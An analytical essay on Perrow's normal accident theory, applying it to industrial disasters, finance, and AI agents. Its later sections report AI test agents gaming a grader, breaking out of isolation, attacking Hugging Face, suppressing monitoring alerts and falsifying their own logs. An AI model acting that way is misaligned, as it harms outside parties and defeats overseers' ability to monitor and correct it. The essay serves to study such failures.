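In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow considers Bhopal, *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*, and concludes that none was a system accident, meaning one caused by the system's structure alone. Designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case, and all four disasters were clearly avoidable. (Vaughan, who studied *Challenger* far more closely, did not think its managers had knowingly gambled.) By the end of 2012, Perrow had reached similar conclusions about the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and Fukushima.

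Perrow changed his mind about whether Fukushima was a normal accident. Three weeks after the meltdowns, Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, listed warnings that the utility TEPCO and its regulators had ignored. A member of Japan's parliament had raised the danger of tsunamis with TEPCO at least 20 times in 2003, and a seismologist had resigned from a safety board in 2006 because it neglected the subject. That November, in the abstract of a longer article, Perrow (2011) nevertheless wrote that normal accidents will inevitably occur and cited Fukushima as the kind of disaster they produce. A year later he concluded that Fukushima was not a normal accident. TEPCO had just admitted to ignoring warnings, which was a fair reason to change his view, though he had already known about many of them.

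Others have applied the theory more broadly than Perrow did. HuffPost's *Causes and Consequences of the BP Oil Catastrophe* calls the Gulf spill a normal accident, while Perrow attributed it to management failures.

Three Mile Island is a bigger problem for Perrow. In his 2012 essay, he defines a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and failures interact to bring down the system anyway. His April 2011 article gives Three Mile Island as the example, but he had already conceded that the company there did not seem to have tried very hard. By the 2012 definition, then, Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. Hopkins had reached the same conclusion by a different argument.

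The definition may be too strict. Some people in every large organization don't try very hard, so investigators who look for such a person will always find one. Perrow knew this, and he warned about hindsight using the example of a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that leaked gas after the company's disaster at Bhopal. Government inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the leak. They returned afterwards, found "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. Yet in 2012 Perrow used the same phrase for Fukushima, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* and the Gulf spill.

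A fairer test is whether the kind of care a well-run company can keep up for decades would have prevented the accident. Even by this test, Fukushima was probably preventable. The emergency generators were reportedly in a basement that could flood, and Perrow thought protecting them would have been cheap.

### The 2008 financial crisis

Sociologists disagreed about whether the theory applied to the financial crisis. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, argue that it did, because the financial sector had become highly complex and tightly coupled. An unusually large number of mortgage defaults set off interactions that bankers and officials were poorly equipped to control. Low interest rates and a government policy of encouraging loans to less creditworthy households had contributed to the crisis.

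Perrow (2010) rejected this use of his own theory in *The meltdown was not an accident*, published in the same volume. He agreed that the system was complex and tightly coupled, but blamed key people who knew how much risk they were imposing on their firms, their clients and the public. Complexity and coupling, he wrote, "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive". He also rejected the suggestion that financiers were victims of a mistaken ideology, because he thought they had crafted it to serve themselves.

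Warnings had come from government agencies, risk assessors inside the firms, the investor Warren Buffett and thousands of articles, and Goldman Sachs bet against loans it was selling to its own clients. This proves that some people knew of the danger, but not that everyone did. Every bet against the mortgages needed somebody to take the other side, and some of those people presumably thought the loans were sound.

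Perrow and his opponents agreed more about the remedy than about the cause. From the 1930s until 1999, American law kept commercial and investment banking in separate firms. Perrow thought this separation gave the system some modularity, meaning that parts could fail without bringing down the rest, and that losing it magnified the risks. Palmer and Maher also want a less complex and less tightly coupled system, but they expect powerful interests to obstruct it. If the separation had lasted, equally greedy bankers would probably have done less damage.

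### Who chose the design, and who bore the risk?

The case for reducing structure to incentives starts from the fact that somebody chose to build every tightly coupled plant. Perrow wrote in 2012 that interactions seemed hard to foresee because designers had emphasized efficiency and speed. The reactors at Fukushima, for example, had smaller and thinner containment shells than the main rival type, which made them cheaper and easier to build. The head of the body that became the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that such reactors were more dangerous, but said that banning them "could well be the end of nuclear power". The spent fuel pools were on the fourth floor so that workers could easily move fuel rods into them from the reactors. TEPCO also put six reactors on one site, where a single loss of power could disable them all.

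The people who gained from such choices often bore only part of the risk. *A Sad Tale of the Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Galligan, 2012) applies liability law to Perrow's theory and describes several rules with this effect. Under an American law of 1851, a shipowner who did not know about the fault behind an accident can limit liability to the value of the ship after the voyage. A sunken ship is worth very little, although people claiming for injury or death can get somewhat more. On an offshore rig, the owner, the oil company and the contractors often agree that each will cover claims by its own employees, whoever caused the accident, so a company that injures another's workers may pay nothing.

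Perrow calls the general pattern the "socialization of risk". He describes a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It hired more traders and cut its staff of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors didn't have time to rate risks properly and came under pressure to accept dangerous properties. More fires and explosions followed. The trading profits more than covered the company's losses, while the public bore the harm. Insurers had once pushed factory owners to be careful, but a change in the currency markets removed the insurers' reason to do so.

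Bad incentives can also create ignorance. *Accidents, Normal* reports that American petrochemical companies contracted out their most dangerous maintenance to firms with inexperienced, poorly paid workers. When those workers died, the deaths did not appear in the petrochemical industry's statistics, so anyone who relied on the figures would have thought the plants safer than they were.

Perrow explains regulators' failures in much the same way. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) notes that he blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's weaknesses on its capture by the industry, its dependence on a few legislators and a shortage of inspectors. Complexity and tight coupling seem to have had little to do with these weaknesses.

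Even so, Galligan reports that Perrow denied that greed or capitalism was the main problem. In a passage from the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that the internet research group CAIDA reproduces, Perrow wrote that "the problems are not with individual motives" and blamed systems that elites had built and could change or abandon. The distinction is subtle, because if elites built the systems for profit, their motives are part of the explanation.

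But a motive for building something is different from a motive for risking an accident. People build nearly every machine because they expect to gain from it, so if any expected gain counts as an incentive, incentives explain nearly every industrial accident, just as ignorance does if it means any lack of foreknowledge. The counterfactual test for incentives is stricter. An owner who did not realize that a compact reactor would be harder to control in an emergency might have built it even if fully liable for the harm.

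TEPCO also had a lot to lose. An earthquake in 2007 had already cost it $5.62 billion. If flood protection for the generators cost $10 million a year and would have saved the company $10 billion in a flood, even a selfish owner should have paid for it as long as the yearly chance of that flood was above one in 1,000. TEPCO seems to have looked after its own interests badly. A former director of the plant said that "the thought of a tsunami never crossed my mind", which sounds more like ignorance than a gamble with other people's lives.

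Perrow attributed such neglect, at least in the United States, to managers having to maximize quarterly profits at plants that run for 40 to 60 years. That is still an incentive explanation, but it concerns the interests of managers and short-term shareholders. Making the company liable would do little to deter managers who expect to leave before anything happens. Public ownership would not necessarily solve the problem either. Perrow thought that state-owned plants in Sweden and France seemed to do better than private ones, but that state ownership did not guarantee safety, and Chernobyl was state-owned.

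### Drift towards the boundary

Incentives can also lead to an accident that nobody chose to risk. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures people working within three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People vary their methods a little from day to day and so discover which changes save money or effort. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them going.

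The drift is hard to notice in a plant with several layers of defence, because weakening one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose a plant has four independent defences, each of which fails one time in 100, and an accident requires all four to fail. The chance of an accident is one in 100 million each time the plant needs them. If one department saves money by letting its defence become ten times less reliable, the chance rises to one in 10 million, which still looks negligible. If all four departments do the same, each manager thinks the risk has grown tenfold, but it has grown 10,000-fold, to one in 10,000.

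Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence that these disasters came from a systematic drift of this kind rather than a coincidence of independent failures. The phrase "aggressive, competitive environment" fits a Soviet power station poorly, though production targets can have similar effects. But his objection to coincidence is a serious one for Perrow, because cost pressure can weaken many safeguards at once, much like a common-mode failure.

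Making the owners fully liable might not stop the drift if no department could see what the others had done. Better information alone might not stop it either, since a company that kept wide safety margins could lose business to one that did not. Full liability and better information together probably would. Drift is therefore not strictly a third cause, but it isn't reducible to incentives alone, because the division of work among departments keeps well-meaning people from seeing the danger.

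Rasmussen recommends showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it. He thinks hidden safety margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them. He also argues that preventing the error that set off an accident would often only have postponed the accident, since some other everyday variation would have set it off later.

### Did Sagan replace the theory?

In his 1999 critique, Hopkins argued that Sagan replaced normal accident theory instead of expanding it when he added interest groups and power. If rivalry between military commands explains the accidents, complexity and coupling may have nothing left to explain. Hopkins was harsher in *Issues in safety science* (2014), where he wrote that the theory "fails to explain any real accident".

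Perrow, who welcomed Sagan's additions, writes in *Accidents, Normal* that risky systems magnify the effects of group interests and bounded rationality, which is another reason accidents in them are inevitable. This answers Hopkins only if the same interests would do less harm in a simpler system. They probably would have done less harm in the case of the bomber over Thule. A crash there would have been only a local disaster if commanders had a day to check whether an attack was real, but they might have had only minutes.

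Hopkins is right that this is no longer the theory of 1984, in which accidents happen without anyone doing anything seriously wrong, but the newer version may explain real disasters better. Perrow may have been right for the wrong reasons, a possibility raised in the title of Le Coze (2015), *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Accidents might be more common in complex, tightly coupled systems partly because the companies that cut costs hardest also build and run their plants with the least slack.

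### An owner who pays for everything

A thought experiment can separate structure from incentives more cleanly than any real disaster. Suppose a plant's owner knows every risk and would bear all the losses from an accident. An accident would cost $10 billion and, without safety measures, has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Each $10 million spent yearly on safety halves that chance.

| Yearly spending on safety | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected yearly loss | Spending plus expected loss | Chance of an accident in a century |
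|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $100 million | $100 million | 63% |
| $10 million | 0.5% | $50 million | $60 million | 39% |
| $20 million | 0.25% | $25 million | $45 million | 22% |
| $30 million | 0.125% | $12.5 million | $42.5 million | 12% |
| $40 million | 0.0625% | $6.25 million | $46.25 million | 6% |

The third $10 million saves $12.5 million in expected losses, so it is worth spending. The fourth would save only $6.25 million, so the owner stops at $30 million and accepts about a 12 per cent chance of an accident in a century. If the accident happens, neither ignorance nor misaligned incentives will have caused it, because the owner knew the odds and pays for the damage.

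American courts have a similar rule for deciding who is negligent. In a series of cases in the 1940s, Judge Learned Hand held that people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

The owner would have been negligent to stop at $20 million but not at $30 million. Galligan remarks that letting such an accident happen is good for society, at least if society cares only about economics. Under a negligence rule, the victims would get nothing, because the owner took reasonable care. Strict liability, which makes the owner pay regardless of fault, leads to the same spending on safety but also gives the owner a reason to consider whether to run the plant at all.

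Perrow would probably have called this a calculated risk, and it does not require a complex system. Structure matters because it affects the price of safety, which is a modest version of the third cause. If the plant were so complex that each halving of the risk cost $40 million, the owner would pay for one halving and stop. The owner would then be accepting a 39 per cent chance of an accident in a century, up from 12 per cent, despite being just as well informed and careful.

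A defender of the incentive explanation can reply that the owner also chose the design. Suppose that a simpler plant would lose $35 million a year in output but have only a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of the same accident. Its total cost would be $36 million, less than the $42.5 million for the complex plant, so an owner who bore every loss would build the simpler one. If the lost output were $60 million, the owner would keep the complex plant and its risk. Full liability therefore removes only the complexity that isn't worth its cost, though that may be a large share of the complexity in real plants.

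### Unlimited losses and a floor under the risk

A larger possible loss makes the owner more careful. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the owner will spend $90 million a year to halve the risk nine times, which leaves about a 0.2 per cent chance of an accident per century. If the loss has no limit, any further reduction in risk is worth its price, so the owner never has a reason to stop spending. An owner who could not bring the chance to zero would do better not to run the plant.

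But no real owner can bear an unlimited loss. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for a $10 billion accident, so at the original annual risk of 1 per cent, its expected loss is only $10 million a year. The first $10 million of safety spending would save it only $5 million, so it spends nothing, and the chance of an accident in a century stays at 63 per cent. Incentives therefore become a problem again for the disasters that matter most, including human extinction, after which nobody would be left to pay or collect damages.

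The result also changes if the design creates some risk that spending cannot reduce. Suppose that half of the original 1 per cent comes from interactions that no safety programme can prevent, while each $10 million spent still halves the remaining risk. An owner facing a $10 billion loss now stops after spending $20 million, which leaves a risk of 0.625 per cent a year, or about 47 per cent over a century. Even unlimited spending could not bring the risk over a century below 39 per cent.

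Perrow's argument needs something like this floor on risk. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2011), he states that good regulation, attention to warnings and careful planning cannot eliminate the possibility of catastrophe. That is true of almost any hazardous activity, and it supports abandoning a technology only if the risk stays high however much people spend on safety, or if the possible loss is so large that even a tiny chance is unacceptable.

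Perrow thought some risky systems could be made safer. In a passage Galligan quotes, he describes two groups besides the systems he would abandon. The first group, which includes parts of marine transport, is hard to do without but could become safer with considerable effort. The second includes chemical plants, airliners and air traffic control, which already correct many of their own faults and could be improved further with modest effort.

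Nobody appears to have measured a floor for any real plant, and doing so would be difficult because an investigator would have to distinguish a risk that spending cannot reduce from one that is merely expensive to reduce. The floor also depends on which changes count as spending. Dulac and colleagues recommend changing the design itself, and a plant designed to have fewer dangerous interactions would have a lower floor. The floor may therefore be real for an owner who has already built a reactor, but it is much less fixed for someone who is still choosing what to build.

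### Structure as a multiplier

Perrow's comment on the financial crisis suggests that structure might contribute to catastrophe mainly by multiplying the effects of ignorance and bad incentives. Complexity gives people more to overlook and makes dishonesty easier to hide, and tight coupling spreads the results of a mistake before anyone can correct it.

The year 2000 provided a rough test of what happens when the multiplier is small. Many computers had not been programmed to handle the new date, and *Accidents, Normal* reports failures in cash machines, credit card systems, power plants and traffic lights, but these remained isolated. Perrow admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Extensive repairs beforehand and unusual alertness on the day also helped keep the failures isolated.

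If the causes simply multiplied, well-informed people with the right incentives would have no accidents. The careful owner's 12 per cent shows that this isn't quite right, since ordinary breakages can still combine. Perrow also thought that production pressure isn't necessary for a system accident but greatly increases the number of small failures that can interact.

The effect can be very large when an accident requires several failures at once. Suppose that one plant in ten is badly run and that its parts fail three times as often as parts elsewhere. Accidents that require only one failure would be three times as common there, and a quarter of them would happen at badly run plants. Accidents that require four independent failures would be 81 times (3⁴) as common, and nine in ten of them would happen at badly run plants.

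This could explain why Perrow found bad management in all seven disasters. If nine in ten major accidents happen at badly run plants, there is about a 48 per cent chance that seven accidents chosen at random all happened at such plants. The numbers are invented, and not every one of the seven disasters needed four failures, but structure could still have some effect of its own even if there were management failures behind every famous disaster. On these figures, bringing every plant up to the better standard would prevent eight in nine of the four-failure accidents. The rest would be normal accidents even by Perrow's 2012 definition.

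## How AI-run systems could make such accidents more likely

AI agents may make systems more complex and more tightly coupled. If these properties multiply the effects of other failings, agents could cause more accidents even without anyone becoming more careless. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each step.

### From models to agents

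Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI programs often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive settings, where errors can spread before anyone detects them. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) concluded that a normal accident involving AI was "only a matter of time".

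These forecasts were about AI that mostly made predictions, sorted images or wrote text. A person or a conventional program usually decided what to do with the output, which left some slack. Bianchi and colleagues expected different algorithms to become tightly coupled once they interacted directly, but direct interaction doesn't always have this effect. Two programs that exchange files once a day, for example, leave people plenty of time to step in.

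Agents have since made direct interaction common. They run code, install software, send one another messages and can work for days. Most of Perrow's traits have a counterpart in such systems:

| Perrow's trait | Counterpart in a system run by AI agents |
|---|---|
| Limited understanding | Engineers can only partly explain why a model produces a given output |
| Indirect information | Supervisors rely on logs and summaries, some of them written by other AI systems |
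| Common-mode connections | Many agents share one model, one password or one software store |
| Feedback loops | One agent's output is another agent's input |
| Delays not possible | Agents may act on a result within seconds |
| Little slack | Often untrue, since operators can pause most agents and restore files from backups |

The last row shows why AI has no single place on Perrow's chart. A programming agent whose changes wait for a human reviewer is complex but loosely coupled, like a university. Agents that trade shares or defend a computer network are more tightly coupled, which puts them closer to a nuclear plant. Leveson and colleagues said it makes more sense to classify designs than whole industries, and the same applies to AI.

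Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large model as one component, which makes a system built around it look simple, only hides the interactions inside the model. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They also object to companies that treat good scores on safety benchmarks as proof that a system is safe, since a model can pass every test and still do harm when combined with other software, hurried staff and a badly chosen task.

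Standard risk analysis may miss such combinations. The classic equation, which Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, take as their starting point, describes risk as a list of possible accidents:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

The classic risk equation describes risk using accident scenarios (sᵢ), their likelihoods (fᵢ) and their consequences (cᵢ). None of the reviewed methods has a term for how well the machines, the operators and the organization work together. One example is a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI model predicts whether leaking gas will become flammable within 200 seconds. If engineers add a monitor for the model and a check on its input data, the classic equation typically shows only a benefit, even if nobody has trained the operators to use them.

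Flehmig and colleagues propose multiplying the risk by a factor between 0 and 2, where a value above 1 means the parts fit together badly. The factor expresses Perrow's complaint about safety devices mathematically, but they offer no tested way to measure the factor. The upper limit also looks too low, because poor management can much more than double the risk of an accident that requires several failures at once.

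### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of fast programs interacting badly predates modern AI. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while one of similar size earlier that year had taken more than five hours.

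High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The price fell 1.7 per cent in that time, and more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

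A simple model shows how the program's rule could become unstable. Let V be the volume in a given minute, B the ordinary volume, and m the number of extra contracts that other traders exchange for each one the program sells:

Vₜ = B + 0.09(1 + m)Vₜ₋₁

Volume settles at about 2.2 times its ordinary level if m is 5, and at ten times if m is 9. If m is above about 10, volume never settles, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts. Real traders do not respond so regularly, but the same rule can be harmless on a calm day and dangerous when other programs react to it more strongly.

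At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. The price steadied and began to rise, but by then the disturbance had reached individual shares. When many firms stopped offering to trade, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their values moments before, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

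The crash fits Perrow's theory well in some ways. The main programs worked as designed, their interaction surprised nearly everyone, and it all happened too fast for people to confer. His remedy of adding slack also worked, even though the pause lasted only five seconds. But the exchange's owner argued that the fund's order was too small a share of the day's trading to explain the crash. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The market's structure probably multiplied the effect of a careless setting and some dishonest orders. The harm was also far easier to reverse than the harm from a meltdown, because exchanges can cancel trades.

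### When every copy makes the same mistake

The trading firms in the 2010 flash crash used different programs, but a company that deploys an AI model may run thousands of copies of it, all with the same faults.

Suppose an unusual signal reaches 1,000 plants on the same day, and a controller has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it. If different people run the plants and err independently, about ten plants will have trouble. If identical copies of one model run them all and respond identically, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will have trouble and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will. The average number of plants in trouble is ten in both cases, but neighbours can help ten plants much more easily than 1,000.

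Conventional software already fails this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, rather than the large fraction of the world's computers that Kroll and colleagues describe. These crashes were enough to ground thousands of flights because so many of the computers belonged to organizations that other people depend on.

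Copies of an AI model are less uniform than copies of an update, because each works from different instructions and a different history, and its output is usually somewhat random. But buying from several companies may not provide much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. This matters most when one AI system checks another's work, because calculations of the safety gained from redundancy assume that the two fail independently.

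### The school at Minab

Armed forces have relied on fast automated systems for decades. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which could identify and engage targets largely by themselves, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In *Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review, winter 2024–25), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that research on such accidents has focused too much on the crews who use military software. He traces many of the causes to how armed forces buy and develop the software, often with little advice from users until changes have become expensive. If he is right, more slack during a battle can only partly make up for decisions made years earlier.

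On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead differ, but a UN mission reported 157, and most accounts put the number of children killed at 120 or slightly more. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Pentagon was using the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

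The building had once belonged to a naval facility. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019, but the note was missed because the military's systems were not connected. As with the warnings before Three Mile Island, people had the right information, but their organizations failed to pass it on.

How much AI contributed is disputed. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI or other data-processing programs were to blame, and that Claude did not itself create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from outdated information. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended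 the site, and reported that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believed a person had made the final decision.

Both statements could be true, and a human signature would not settle the question. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails but had little power to prevent the failure. An officer who approves a target in minutes, using a database that still lists the building as a naval facility, has little chance of catching the error.

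The official inquiry has not resolved the matter. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes a Bloomberg account of the unreleased review, which lists outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline mentions only AI, one of the four factors listed.

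On present evidence, Minab is a poor example of a normal accident. Bombing the wrong building because of an old record is a familiar kind of failure. In 1999, American aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at its former address. There was also plenty of slack, since the military had more than six years after the analyst's note to correct the entry for Minab.

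AI may still have made the old error harder to catch. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If comparing old and new satellite images took two hours per target, checking them all would have taken 250 analysts a full eight-hour day. Producing targets faster without adding people to check them uses up slack that had protected against errors, perhaps without anyone knowing it. But commanders chose that pace, so this is also a case of production pressure.

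### The attack on Hugging Face

The second event of 2026 comes much closer to Perrow's definition. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

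Several modest faults combined. The designers of the test had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. The agents all installed software from the same store, which its makers had not designed to stop users from noticing or contacting one another. Within hours of making contact, agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they expected the grader to check how they had obtained those answers, a check OpenAI had never set up. Much of their later effort went into finding out how to deceive the grader, and this was largely why hundreds of them attacked another company.

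The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applied Perrow's label to the event within weeks. The event fits Perrow's criterion of complexity. A software store linking agents that should be separate is a common-mode connection, and it is hard to believe that anyone had traced the path from an impossible task to a break-in at another company.

The coupling was looser than it looks. The agents began exchanging messages on the evening of 8 July, found a way into Hugging Face's systems on the 11th, and lost access on the 13th. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, reports that a conference talk by OpenAI's team dispelled the idea that everything had happened too fast for anyone to stop it. But a discovery spread very quickly among the agents. After one of them shared a working method, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack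 that day. People had days to intervene, but only if they noticed what was happening. Activity fell sharply on the 12th because many agents' runs ended, which may have been luck, as METR could not determine why they ended.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, which the state considers "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). California wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major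 AI laboratory has identified.

California is a party to the case and has an interest in making the attack sound predictable, but part of its claim has independent support. OpenAI itself says that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that a model had gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's defence also helps California here, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every laboratory has identified it.

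OpenAI had called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", which is close to "unique", the label Perrow thought owners liked best. As at Three Mile Island, people could have foreseen the general danger without foreseeing the exact sequence. Someone who responded to the message boards in May by separating the agents or watching them more closely could probably have prevented the attack without knowing about impossible tasks or imaginary checks. If so, the attack was partly a failure to learn from near misses.

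This supports the main historical claim of Kroll and colleagues, that people knew the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act. They call it a misconception that these disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions. They are less consistent when they also cite Perrow's lesson that working components can combine in unforeseen ways. The July attack suggests how both claims can be true, since the interaction was surprising but the hazard was familiar.

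### Parts that pursue goals

The valves and pumps in Perrow's accidents stick or leak regardless of what happens next, but an AI agent pursues a goal, at least in the sense that it keeps trying different means until one produces a particular result. METR found that agents recognized that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, mostly because they expected it to help the group. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), written by a reliability engineer, remarks that the trouble came less from a mistake than from behaviour nobody would have expected.

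This changes how likely rare combinations are. Suppose a safeguard has a gap that each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting. Faulty equipment that strained the safeguard 100 times a year would hit the gap about once in 1,000 years. If 1,200 agents made 100 attempts each, the chance that at least one would hit it is about 70 per cent, and that agent could tell the rest. The calculation assumes independent attempts. Copies of one model might all try the same things, which in this case would make them less likely to find the gap.

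Unlike a stuck valve, an AI system pursuing a goal can also act against the safeguards that are supposed to work independently of it. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. During the July attack, some agents learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. It searched them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing, and discovered that the search had missed some cases. The tampering was complicated enough to explain the missed cases, but it is still a concern that the model used for checking resembled the agents being checked.

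It is easy to exaggerate how alike the agents were. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack soon joined in, but they had already chosen to use an unauthorized board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 per cent of the total. Most of the others probably never found it, so nobody knows how many would have refused.

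The theory already covered some goal-seeking parts, because its systems always included people. The officers at Malmstrom who rigged their missiles in 1962 had a goal, as would the insiders Sagan feared might be among the guards. Rasmussen's account of workers drifting towards the limits of safety fits the AI agents better than Perrow's account of valves does, though the agents drifted in only five days.

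The comparison has a limit. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that the people who run a system are trying in good faith to avoid failure. That assumption is usually fair for nuclear operators, who live near the plant, but it does not hold for an agent that was rewarded in training for passing tests. The agents also showed habits that the Berkeley researchers admired on aircraft carriers, such as sharing information constantly and helping colleagues without waiting for orders, but these habits made the accident worse.

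Perrow's theory can therefore explain how a fault in one test reached another company and why the test's designers did not see the path, but not why the agents went looking for one. To explain that, investigators need to know what the training rewarded, which is a question about the agents' incentives rather than the owners'.

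## How AI could make such accidents less likely

System accidents are hard to foresee because parts can combine in so many ways, and AI can check combinations far faster than people can. It could also find warnings that an organization has received and lost. It would help less with bad incentives, since an owner who gains by ignoring an engineer's warning can ignore an AI's warning too.

### Searching designs

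One engineer would need about 345,000 working years to check all 41 billion sets of four parts in a 1,000-part plant. If 10,000 copies of an AI model each checked one set a second, they would finish in 48 days, though checking all sets of five would still take them 26 years. A sensible search would skip parts that cannot affect each other, so the real job might be much smaller.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than speed. Suppose that one in a billion sets of four is dangerous, and that the AI finds all of these but also flags one in a million harmless sets. The engineers would get about 41 real dangers among 41,000 false ones. At an hour each, sorting them would take about 20 working years, which is feasible for a team designing a reactor, but an operator with two minutes to act could not use the list.

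*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) makes the same point with the example of police cameras. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91 per cent of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought that officers could cope with so many false alarms if they had time to check each one, but not if they were facing someone who might be armed. AI's help with foresight is therefore most useful at the design stage, when there is still time to check its warnings.

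The best measurements come from software. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched large programs for security flaws without human help. They found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted, more than three-quarters of them, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. But a flaw in one program is more like a faulty valve than an unexpected interaction between several working parts.

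A mathematical proof can go further, because it covers every possible input without anyone having to list the combinations. Proofs about software have been rare because they take so much work. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, the core of an operating system, after roughly 20 person-years of work on about 8,700 lines of code. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) points out that AI systems can now solve important open problems in mathematics. Proofs like the one for seL4 should therefore take much less human work.

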